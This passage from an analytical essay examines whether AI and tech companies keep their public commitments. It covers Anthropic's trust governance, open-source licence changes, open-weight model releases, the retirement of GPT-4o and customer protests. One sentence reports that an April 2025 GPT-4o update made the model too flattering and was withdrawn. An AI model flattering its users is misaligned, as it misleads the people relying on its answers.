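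Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. This would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares that vote on only a few matters, and it fits a failsafe that requires more than a bare majority. But the summary on the filing's cover doesn't list those matters or the number of votes needed, so his reading can't be checked against it. Under the charter in force in early October, nobody could convert the Class T share into an ordinary one without the trust's consent. From this, loops inferred that any way to bypass the trustees had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still called the trust opaque for this reason.

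If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees hold the balance of power, as OpenAI's did in 2023, but with a formal vote. They also own shares, so they would lose money if the company protected the public at great cost to itself.

So the founders would probably win most disputes for now. The trust's position should improve as they leave, because nobody will hold a majority of the general vote once the Class F share lapses. KSL reports that the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. A person deciding whether to trust Anthropic over the next five years should look mainly at the founders. Over 20 years, the trustees and how they choose their successors may matter more.

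Anthropic still needs money, regardless of the founders' votes and the trust. Zinner reports that the company owes about $70.7 billion under contracts in the 12 months after September 2026, mostly for computing. Its suppliers have no votes, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Nobody has shown that a supplier has used those contracts to influence Anthropic's policies.

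### xAI and Etsy

A company can give up its public benefit status without announcing it, as xAI did. Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit company. In August 2025 CNBC reported, from state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. At about the same time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission. Musk controlled xAI, so no outside shareholder could have stopped the change. It is hard to identify any user who lost something specific because of it.

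Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 but never had the legal status of a public benefit corporation. B Lab, a private nonprofit, certifies companies that meet its social and environmental standards. After Etsy went public in April 2015, B Lab's rules gave it until 2017 to convert to a public benefit corporation, which at the time required the approval of two-thirds of its shareholders.

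Etsy's share price fell well below its first-day level. In May 2017, under pressure from investors who wanted lower costs, the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, and Etsy began laying off staff. In November his successor, Josh Silverman, announced that Etsy would let the certification lapse instead of converting. Etsy raised its commission on sales from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022. A public benefit charter would not have prohibited those increases. But sellers had no vote, and the investors who could remove Etsy's chief executive cared more about its profits than its certification.

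Anthropic's founders are much safer from this kind of pressure than Dickerson was, because ordinary shareholders can't outvote them. Users can infer a lot from this about who will make the company's decisions, but much less about what those decisions will be, since Musk was equally secure at xAI.

### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, compare OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted an independent board whose members chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, calls the merger agreement unique from the outset.

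The two sides kept most of their disagreements private for two decades. In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which Unilever had wanted to keep. Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories. The independent board sued, and they settled that December without undoing the deal.

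Unilever's relationship with Ben & Jerry's got worse. Unilever removed the brand's chief executive, David Stever, in 2025, and co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest. Unilever then split off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which introduced a nine-year limit on board service that forced out the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board.

Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians of this kind can hurt investors and their own mission at once. The evidence of harm to the mission is good, because the licensee ended up with permanent rights that the board had tried to deny it. The harm to investors is less clear. Gioino reports that Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in the six months after the announcement, but that period ended with investors reacting angrily to Unilever's £50 billion bid for another company's consumer health business, which was unrelated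 to the ice cream dispute.

Ben & Jerry's independent board lasted 21 years before a dispute became expensive enough for Unilever to bypass it. Unilever could do so in 2022 because it owned the business and could sell part of it. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects directors of the parent company itself, and the whole board would have to vote on such a sale.

### Companies that foundations own

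Fried and Reiter count Ben & Jerry's as the only earlier case of self-appointed guardians who can override investors for the sake of a mission, but this depends on a narrow definition. In Denmark, charitable foundations whose boards often choose their own members control some of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the company's shares but has 77% of the votes, and outside investors buy the rest of the shares without much complaint.

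Steen Thomsen and colleagues at Copenhagen Business School found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. Supporters of foundation ownership often cite an estimate from this research that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others.

But founders usually give foundations companies that are already established and profitable. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of every 100 new companies reach the age of 20 and 10 reach the age of 40. If founders give foundations only companies that are already 20 years old, half of the foundation-owned companies will reach 40, compared with 10% of all new companies, even if foundation ownership has no effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry, but a founder who gives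 a company away may also have run it more cautiously from the start, which is harder to measure.

A company can also survive without keeping its promises to customers, and one that lasts 40 years may do so by changing its terms whenever it needs to. Mozilla, which is owned by a foundation, has survived but withdrew its promise never to sell users' data.

Foundations are not always patient owners. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, its foundation pressed for faster change, and the chairman and six other directors left the board. The foundation's income depends on the company, so it had the same reason as any large investor to want better results. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar interest in OpenAI's share price, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company.

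## Whether licences have held, and what happened to openness

Charters and trusts affect who makes a company's later decisions. An irrevocable licence takes some of those decisions away, because no later owner or board can cancel the rights it gives other people to what the company has already released. But the company can still release its next version on worse terms or keep it private.

If a company publishes version 1 of a program under an irrevocable open licence, then bans commercial use of version 2, a business that relies on version 1 can keep running, changing and selling it. But it won't get the company's later fixes, so somebody else has to maintain the old version. Those who do so create a fork, an independent continuation of the project from its last freely licensed version. The licence permits this, but they also need the skill and money to do it.

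### Who can change the terms

The copyright in code belongs to the programmer who wrote it or to their employer. Many companies therefore ask outside contributors to sign an agreement that transfers the copyright or lets the company release their work on any terms. A company that has this agreement from every contributor can change the licence of the next version without asking them.

Without those signatures, the company's freedom to change the terms depends on the existing licence. Under a "copyleft" licence such as the GPL, anyone who distributes a changed version must use the same licence, so the company would need every other copyright owner's consent to use different terms. The Linux kernel has thousands of contributors, so asking them all would be unrealistic. Shared copyright is a much weaker barrier under a "permissive" licence such as BSD or Apache 2.0, because anyone can put the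 code into a product with stricter terms as long as they keep the original notices.

*Why Memory Components Fail* (Dmitrenko, 2026) catalogues changes to open-source data software and attributes every licence change to agreements that gave one company rights over contributors' code. That explanation is probably too simple. In *Redis’ License is BSD and will remain BSD (2018)*, himi (2024), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, pointed to code in the Redis database whose copyright belonged to another company, Red Hat. Redis could still change its terms because its old licence was permissive.

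Control of a project's name can matter as much as copyright. In April 2025 Synadia, the main company behind the messaging system NATS, tried to take the project back from the foundation that hosted it and put it under a restrictive licence. The foundation insisted on its right to the name, and within weeks the two sides agreed that NATS would stay under Apache 2.0. But a foundation can't prevent every restriction on access. Buoyant employs all the core maintainers of Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs. In 2024 it stopped publishing free stable releases, which most users installed, and offered them only in a paid product. The source code stayed under Apache 2.0.

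### Dungeons & Dragons and a missing word

In 2000 Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the game Dungeons & Dragons, created the Open Game License. It let anyone sell adventures and even whole games based on the core rules. In 2008 Wizards put the game's fourth edition under a more restrictive licence. Paizo, a smaller publisher, built a rival game called Pathfinder from the third-edition rules, which were still under the old licence. For a time Pathfinder outsold Dungeons & Dragons in American hobby shops. Wizards went back to the open licence for the fifth edition.

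In early January 2023 journalists obtained a draft of version 1.1, which would have replaced the original. According to The Conversation, it required creators to register their products, charged royalties to companies earning more than $750,000 a year, and let Wizards of the Coast change the terms later. Under the leaked text (Wizards of the Coast, 2023), creators who refused could not earn income from rules-based content made on or after 13 January, eight days after the leak became public, unless they negotiated a separate deal.

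The original licence was "perpetual", but it did not contain the word "irrevocable". Wizards could argue that a perpetual licence has no end date but its owner can still withdraw it. The licence also allowed people to use any "authorized" version, and in the draft, Wizards declared the old version no longer authorized.

Publishers had good replies. The only reason the licence listed for ending it was a breach that the publisher failed to correct within 30 days. Wizards had also told publishers on its website that they could keep using an earlier version if they disliked a later one. Ryan Dancey, who had led the creation of the licence, said Wizards never meant to keep a power to revoke it. These seem the stronger arguments, especially for books already on sale, but no court ruled on them, and few small publishers could have afforded a lawsuit.

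After the outcry, Wizards said the leaked text was only a draft meant to encourage feedback, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2023). On 19 January it offered to put the core mechanics under a Creative Commons licence, which a Wizards executive said would give them to everyone "Forever" (Gordon, 2023). D&D Beyond's *Starting the OGL ‘Playtest’* promised a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence for much of the rest. But Wizards still planned to withdraw the old licence, and the protests continued.

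On 27 January Wizards gave up. It left the old licence alone and released the fifth edition's entire reference rules under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use with attribution. Wizards can't alter or revoke that release, as the law firm CMS notes in *Dungeons, Dragons, and the Perils of Intellectual Property Licensing*. The Open Gaming Foundation (2023) judged the position "stable and safe" and gave much of the credit to pressure from the community. Publishers ended up with a firmer licence than before, but because of the missing word they had spent three weeks not knowing whether they still had a business. The release also covered only the rules of that time. Wizards published its revised rules on the same terms in 2025, though it had no obligation to.

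### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Three software companies changed their licences between 2021 and 2024. Each complained that others, mainly large cloud companies such as Amazon, were making money from its software without sharing enough of the work.

| Software and its use | Old licence | Licence changed | Fork | Return to an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, for searching data | Apache 2.0 | February 2021 | OpenSearch, April 2021 | August 2024 |
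| HashiCorp's Terraform, for setting up cloud systems | Mozilla Public License | August 2023 | OpenTofu, August 2023 | None by May 2026 |
| Redis, for storing data in fast memory | BSD | March 2024 | Valkey, March 2024 | May 2025 |

Two of the companies had promised not to change their licences. Elastic said in 2018 that it would never change the licence of its Apache-licensed code. In August that year, Redis (2018) wrote of its core software's licence, "It is BSD and will always remain BSD." Redis kept this promise for five years and seven months. Willison (2024) noted that Redis was dropping the licence after 15 years and contributions from more than 700 people.

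The versions these companies had already released stayed free, which made the forks possible. The companies made their promises about later versions only in blog posts. Redis also can't say that circumstances surprised it, because it had already complained in its 2018 post about cloud providers selling services based on code they hadn't written.

The complaint was also weaker for Redis than for the others. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted code contributions to the three projects before and after the licence changes. In the last year of the old Redis licence, 12 regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of the commits (saved changes to the code), while six Redis employees made 28%. Redis employees added more lines, though a few large changes inflated that figure. Elastic's and HashiCorp's employees wrote 90% or more of the new lines in their projects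 before and after the changes.

All 12 regular outside contributors to Redis stopped contributing regularly within six months. Valkey attracted 29 contributors from ten companies in the same period, and 18 of them had worked on Redis. OpenTofu had 31 contributors from 11 organizations in its first year, none of whom had contributed to Terraform before. OpenSearch depended more on one company. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of OpenSearch's new lines of code in the first year and 63% in the year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024.

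Foster measured who wrote the code, which is weak evidence of how many customers switched or whether the forks will last. Foster also cites the research firm RedMonk, which found no evidence that changing licences had improved the companies' financial results.

Elastic and Redis later partly returned to open source by offering the AGPL, a copyleft licence that requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer its users the modified code. Redis's creator, Salvatore Sanfilippo, wrote on his blog that he was happy Redis was "open source software again". But the AGPL is stricter than the licences users had before, and Redis had reported in 2018 that some large companies' policies forbade it.

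These were well-known cases, so licence changes may be less common than they suggest. Dmitrenko looked at 105 projects between 2018 and May 2026 and found that 25 of them, or 24%, had at least one adverse event, such as a tighter licence or the removal of free features. Only 15 had tightened their licences. The rate of adverse events was 46% among venture-funded projects controlled by one company, and 2.5% among foundation-governed projects without venture funding. No foundation-governed project changed to a restrictive licence.

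The sample wasn't random, and it probably missed projects that faded quietly. Investors may also choose projects whose owners would have tightened their terms anyway. Still, the gap is large, and the NATS case suggests how a foundation might help cause it.

### When Spanish Wikipedians left over advertising

A fork can succeed even if most readers eventually return to the original. In February 2002 Larry Sanger, who helped run Wikipedia, mentioned that Bomis, the company paying for it, might start selling ads on the site within months. Edgar Enyedy and most of the active Spanish-language contributors objected. Wikipedia's licence let anyone copy the articles, so the contributors copied the Spanish ones to a server at the University of Seville and started a rival called Enciclopedia Libre.

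The Spanish Wikipedia took more than two years to overtake the fork. By then the whole project belonged to the Wikimedia Foundation, a nonprofit created in 2003, and Wikipedia has never sold advertising. Enyedy has claimed that the fork forced this outcome, but that is hard to prove because contributors in other languages disliked advertising too. Still, the Spanish contributors had the right to take the archive with them, which Reddit's moderators lacked in 2023.

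### OpenAI, from open research to open weights

AI companies usually own their models outright, so they can change the licence terms for the next model without the consent of outside contributors.

When OpenAI started in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. About three weeks later Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, wrote to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Elon Musk replied "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit. The exchange suggests that the founders had not privately agreed to stay open, but it also means that the public had heard a more generous version of the plan than the founders had.

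In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because of concerns about misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the largest in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training data as well as its weights, citing both competition and safety. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI had warned that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, but it had not given competition as a reason.

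Competition later pushed towards openness. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong reasoning model that anyone could download, and within days Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. In August OpenAI published two open-weight models under Apache 2.0, its first open language models since GPT-2. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model whose weights it kept private.

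### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta made the most prominent case for openness. In July 2024 it released the weights of its largest model, Llama 3.1, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was committed to open-source AI. He argued that openness would not undercut Meta's revenue, because selling access to models was not its business. That was a reason to believe him, but only while Meta's business stayed the same. In an interview that April, he had said Meta might keep a model private if its abilities changed enough to make release irresponsible.

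A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI division, without publishing the weights. By July, when it published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*, Meta was also running an API for its models, so giving weights away might now cost it some sales.

But Meta later returned to open releases. In August it released a small model with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). In October it published an 816-billion-parameter version of Muse Spark itself. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model for free. It would have been wrong to read the 2024 letter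 as a promise to publish every leading model, or to conclude in April 2026 that Meta had finished with open weights.

xAI promised to publish its models late. It released Grok-1 under Apache 2.0 in March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk had sued OpenAI, partly for being closed. In February 2025 Musk said xAI would publish Grok 2 once Grok 3 was stable, probably within a few months. The weights came out that August, by which time xAI was already selling Grok 4. The new licence also prohibited using Grok 2 to train other companies' models, which Apache 2.0 would have allowed. Musk said Grok 3 would follow in about six months, so even on schedule it would be a year old.

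Chinese developers have differed in how much they release. DeepSeek published R1, its best model at the time, under the very permissive MIT licence, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that the company would not become closed. Alibaba published many of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but offered its largest, Qwen3-Max, only through its own services when it launched in September 2025. Publishing weights helps these companies win foreign customers who would not send data to China. That incentive could weaken once the companies are better established abroad, and Liang's remark is a weak substitute for it. For now, Chinese developers seem to have kept a lead in open models, since Meta claimed first place for its October release only among American ones.

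### What the licence on a model is worth

Apache 2.0 grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence for any purpose. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 contains neither the word "perpetual" nor "irrevocable". It prohibits certain uses and requires developers to display "Built with Llama". Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out need separate permission from Meta, and people and companies based in the European Union get no rights in the model. Meta can end the licence if a developer breaks these terms, but it did not reserve a right to end it at will. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, says Llama's licence does not meet it.

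Whatever the licence, a company can't in practice recall weights it has released. People copy them to their own computers within hours, and the company has no way to find or delete the copies, so it can't repair a dangerous flaw in them either. Nobody else can retire a developer's copy, change its behaviour overnight or add advertisements to it, as a company can with a model behind an API.

Few people can run the largest models themselves. Muse Spark Open, for example, needs two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. But several hosting companies offer it, so a customer who dislikes one company's price can use the same model through another.

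Open weights keep working, but people have less reason to use them as newer models overtake them. Anyone can still download GPT-2, but hardly anyone would choose it for serious work. Programmers can keep a software fork competitive by improving its source code a little at a time. People can adjust a model's weights too, but building a much better successor usually means training a new model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and requires data that the original company rarely publishes. Open weights therefore protect a product that already works well with today's model much better than they protect a business that always needs the best one.

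### Measuring what companies disclose

A company can publish a model's weights without explaining how it built the model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing power, testing, users and policies.

| Edition | Companies | Questions | Where the answers came from | Average score |
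|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The researchers' search of public information | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Reports from the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Reports from 7 companies; the researchers' search for the other 6 | 41 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives Meta the highest score in the first edition, 54, and Amazon the lowest, 12. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same questions but let companies publish information in the reports they submitted. On average, each company disclosed something new on about 17 questions, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. Companies evidently could have disclosed more earlier, and they did so when asked.

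The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) made several questions stricter. For example, it no longer gave credit for describing a language model as capable of "text generation". It also added companies that disclose little, including xAI and Midjourney, which scored 14 each. Without those two, the average would have been nearly 46. The new average is still 4 points above the first one (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), but so many questions are new that the comparison is of very little use.

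Comparing companies within each edition avoids some of this problem, because they all faced the same questions. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI, the two that had once promoted their openness most, ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second-to-last in 2025. Between the second and third editions, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2 to 6. The stricter questions can't easily explain why Meta fell so much further than Google, since both submitted reports.

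Open weights were a poor guide to other kinds of disclosure. Among companies that publish weights, IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30 or less. Writer scored 72 without publishing the weights of its main model. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer all sell mainly to businesses, which may need to know about a model's data and risks before they build on it.

Fewer companies now take part. The researchers approached 19 companies in 2024 and received 14 reports, but in 2025 they approached 23 and received seven. Some companies that still took part disclosed less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not for the model that the researchers scored in 2025.

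## Whether competition and customer protest have held companies to their word

A company that stops answering the Transparency Index's questions pays no fine and breaks no contract, so any penalty has to come from its customers. They can leave, or they can stay and complain. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calls these responses exit and voice, after the economist Albert Hirschman. Companies usually take a complaint more seriously when the customer could go elsewhere, so customers' influence depends heavily on how easily they can leave an AI service.

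### How easily customers can leave

Developers can switch companies more easily than other customers, because many AI companies accept requests in the format that OpenAI uses. A developer can often try a rival's model by changing a web address, an access key and the model's name. Rivals also have a reason to sell what another company drops. Anthropic advertised Claude as ad-free in the same month that OpenAI began testing ads.

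Many businesses use several models. In a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37% said they used five or more, up from 29% a year earlier. But few businesses switch suppliers. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025 and found that only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models through APIs had fallen from 50% to 25% since the end of 2023. Both findings can be true because, in a fast-growing market, a company can keep most of its customers and still lose its lead if new customers go elsewhere. Such a company has some reason to keep its terms attractive.

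Consumers seem to shop around less. Andreessen Horowitz reported at the end of 2025 that fewer than 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users had visited another leading chatbot. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on subscribers' past conversations, so those who switch start with an assistant that has less information about them. People who have connected their email and calendar also have to do so again.

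Large customers often sign contracts for a year or more, and bundling can make a rival seem like an extra expense. In January 2025 Google added Gemini to its Workspace business plans and raised their prices, so a Workspace customer that preferred Claude would pay for both. That same month Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to household Microsoft 365 subscriptions and raised their prices too. Australia's consumer regulator later sued, alleging that Microsoft had hidden a cheaper plan without Copilot from about 2.7 million subscribers.

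AI companies have made it easier for users to move some of their history to a new assistant. In March 2026 Anthropic promoted a tool that gives people a request to paste into their old assistant. The old assistant writes out what it has stored about them, and they paste the answer into Claude. Google introduced a similar tool for Gemini that month, and it also accepts exported chat files. These tools can carry over facts and preferences, but they can't transfer a connected calendar or make the new model respond like the old one. Anthropic and Google had more to gain from easy switching than OpenAI did, since ChatGPT had the most users to lose.

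For businesses, the hardest thing to move may be data held by a third company. Andrusko (2025) describes in *The API Battleground* how Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, stopped outside tools from copying Slack messages in bulk. Andrusko, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, repeats a colleague's remark that the best companies of this kind have "hostages, not customers". An AI assistant that depends on Slack messages becomes less useful, however good its own terms are.

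Andrusko doesn't think customers are helpless, though. When banks tried to block Plaid, which connects bank accounts to financial apps, many customers were more willing to leave the bank than the app. He expects companies to keep access open but make it slower and more expensive, which would be harder to protest against than a sudden cut-off. His firm invests in start-ups that need this access, so he has an interest in the outcome, but there is precedent for his prediction, since Twitter and Reddit both used prices to shut developers out.

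### GPT-4o came back for six months

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, by Wu's count. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave users no transition period.

The next day Altman said OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for people on the Plus plan and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". On 12 August OpenAI made it available by default to all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again, as VentureBeat reported. Free users didn't get it back. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, described people cancelling their plans, which free users could not threaten to do. But running an extra model for hundreds of millions of free users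 would also have cost far more, so the cancellations may not fully explain why only paying customers got it back.

People objected to the removal of GPT-4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a 2026 analysis of 1,482 posts about the removal, found signs of attachment to the model as a companion in 27% of them. Other people had spent months fitting the model into their work, and the paper quotes one who called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business".

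OpenAI could also defend replacing GPT-4o as good for users. It had withdrawn an April 2025 update that made the model too flattering, and it said GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance. Some of the people who most wanted GPT-4o back may have been those it served worst. That possibility was a reason to help them move gradually, but OpenAI took the model away overnight.

Paying customers did not fully regain what they had lost. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that it could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o.

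OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that figure included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o, the share among paying customers would have been higher. OpenAI also said that feedback about GPT-4o had shaped the personality of its newer models and the controls over their tone.

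Altman had not said how much notice would be "plenty", so nobody could show that 15 days broke his promise. Developers get much more notice. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI gave them six months' warning that it would shut down several later models. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), versions of GPT-4o itself are due to remain in the API until 14 January 2027, 11 months after ChatGPT users lost it. But ChatGPT users could not simply move to the API to keep the model they knew. Wu found that on 17 February, four days after the retirement, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked ChatGPT's GPT-4o, and that it had not preserved that later version as a fixed, dated release.

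The protest therefore delayed the decision without reversing it. Paying customers gained about six months, a promise of notice and possibly a warmer successor. Some continued campaigning. Wu collected 61,846 original posts carrying the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, but this doesn't show how many people took part, since one person can write hundreds of posts.

The Chinese report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) describes a supporter who, by October 2026, was asking OpenAI to publish the weights of the retired GPT-4o. He complained that OpenAI had retired the model as outdated yet considered it too valuable ever to release. Publishing the weights would let users keep GPT-4o for good, but OpenAI could no longer fix the behaviour that had worried the company.

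### Customers moved after the Pentagon deal

When OpenAI took on classified work after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, unhappy ChatGPT customers had an obvious alternative in Anthropic's Claude. Sensor Tower (2026) estimates that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT about four times as often on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. From then until 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times the level of the previous 30 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775% that Saturday, and by Monday Claude was the most downloaded app in the United States across all phone systems.

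These figures show a real reaction, but not how many customers OpenAI lost. If, say, one ChatGPT user in 1,000 deletes the app on an ordinary day, four days at three times that rate would remove 1.2% of users instead of 0.4%. Some of the extra 0.8% could still use their accounts on a computer. Download rankings also favour the newcomer, because people who already have ChatGPT on their phones don't need to download it again.

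ChatGPT still had 250.5 million daily users on phones worldwide, according to ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash*. Claude's web traffic had grown 43% in a month and nearly 300% in a year, according to the same article. The yearly figure averages about 12% a month, so Claude's traffic was growing much faster than usual. Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials a few weeks earlier may explain part of the faster growth.

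The departures did not visibly reduce ChatGPT's total audience. Willison put it at 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and by September 2026 it had grown by about 70%, to 1.2 billion. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but a company growing at that rate can withstand a weekend of departures.

OpenAI changed its contract, but only by adding the wording on surveillance, which cost it no revenue. Customers were not solely responsible for that change, because employees at OpenAI and Google had also supported Anthropic's limits.

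Consumers can reward a company for keeping its word, as Anthropic's new customers did, but they would have struggled to make up for the billions of dollars Anthropic feared losing. A million extra subscriptions at $20 a month would bring in $240 million a year.

### When competition makes a promise harder to keep

Competition can also push a company to break a promise. Suppose a company has 100 customers, earns $5 a month from each, and could earn another $2 from each by breaking a promise. If nobody leaves, its monthly profit rises from $500 to $700. Its profit would fall below $500 only if at least 29 customers left.

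Now suppose competition has cut the ordinary profit to $1 per customer. Breaking the promise raises the company's total from $100 to $300, and 67 customers would have to leave to wipe out the gain. If *m* is the ordinary profit per customer and *g* is the extra profit from breaking the promise, the share of customers who must leave is *g*/(*m* + *g*), which rises as *m* falls. Competition makes it easier for customers to leave, but it can also reduce the profit a company loses when they do. A free user who costs more to serve than they bring in has even less bargaining power, unless the company needs a large audience to attract advertisers or investors.

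Rivals that never made the promise add to this pressure. OpenAI and Google already trained on consumers' chats by default, while Anthropic largely did not until August 2025. Once Anthropic followed them, unhappy users had few well-known alternatives to switch to. Anthropic also cited competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

As with Facebook, competition mostly protects promises that customers can see being broken. Customers notice ads at once, so a rival can win them over by not showing any. They are unlikely to notice that a company has stopped training on their chats, but they may notice if its model falls behind. A safety pause is even harder to sell to customers, who would have to accept an older model while most of the benefit went to other people.

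### Meta put its business terms on hold

In October 2026 Meta was preparing new terms for businesses that use Facebook, Instagram and its other services. The terms let Meta's software crawl any website associated with a business account and let Meta use the content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train" and protect its products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*). Meta had not promised to leave these websites alone, so the proposal would have worsened its terms without breaking a commitment. But Meta paused the terms after widespread criticism, which shows that public protest can make it retreat.

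Meta's new business terms were due to take effect on 30 October. Harvard's Nieman Lab reported on 15 October that three legal experts thought Meta could use them to justify scraping news sites for AI training. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way for a business to refuse the terms except by deleting its account.

The day after the report, Meta deleted the word "train" and limited the use of the content to "advertising and business products". Heer (2026), in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, noted that lawyers still thought the clause allowed broad scraping, perhaps even of sites that had disallowed crawlers in a robots.txt file. Manic (2026), in *Meta Paused Its New Business Terms*, pointed out that Meta had kept the word "develop", which could plausibly cover training a model.

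The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) quotes Meta spokesman Andy Stone as saying the clause was meant to get accurate information about products for sale, not to scrape news. If so, Meta could have limited the clause to product listings.

Publishers were already organised, and the News/Media Alliance (2026), an American trade body, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal" on 16 October. A week later Meta moved the start date to 20 November. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026) says this followed its "active engagement" with the company. On 28 October a Norwegian court suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, and Stone promised "a full consultation" with the industry the same day. The CMA opened a formal investigation two days later. A Brazilian court also issued an order against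 the terms.

On 5 November, Meta took down its preview of the terms and said they would not take effect on the 20th (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). Two US senators from opposing parties had already asked Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms.

The order of events suggests that publicity was enough to change a word, while the delays had more to do with regulators and courts. This is uncertain because publishers also prompted much of the official action. The News Media Association and the Movement for an Open Web took their concerns to the CMA, and the Norwegian companies brought their own case.

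Meta has paused the updated terms but not withdrawn them, and a consultation does not give publishers a veto. Norwegian publishers want Meta to respect their refusals, pay for journalism used in AI products under separate agreements, and not demote publishers who decline. The protest stopped Meta from extending its rights, but its existing advertising terms remain in force. *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* (Southern, 2026) reports that those terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. The CMA's case might remove the rights Meta already has, because it also covers the existing terms, according to *Meta faces UK probe over planned terms* (Rijo, 2026).

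### Which protests worked

Four conditions help sort these cases: whether customers could see the harm, whether they were organised, whether they could switch to an alternative, and whether the company had not yet implemented the change.

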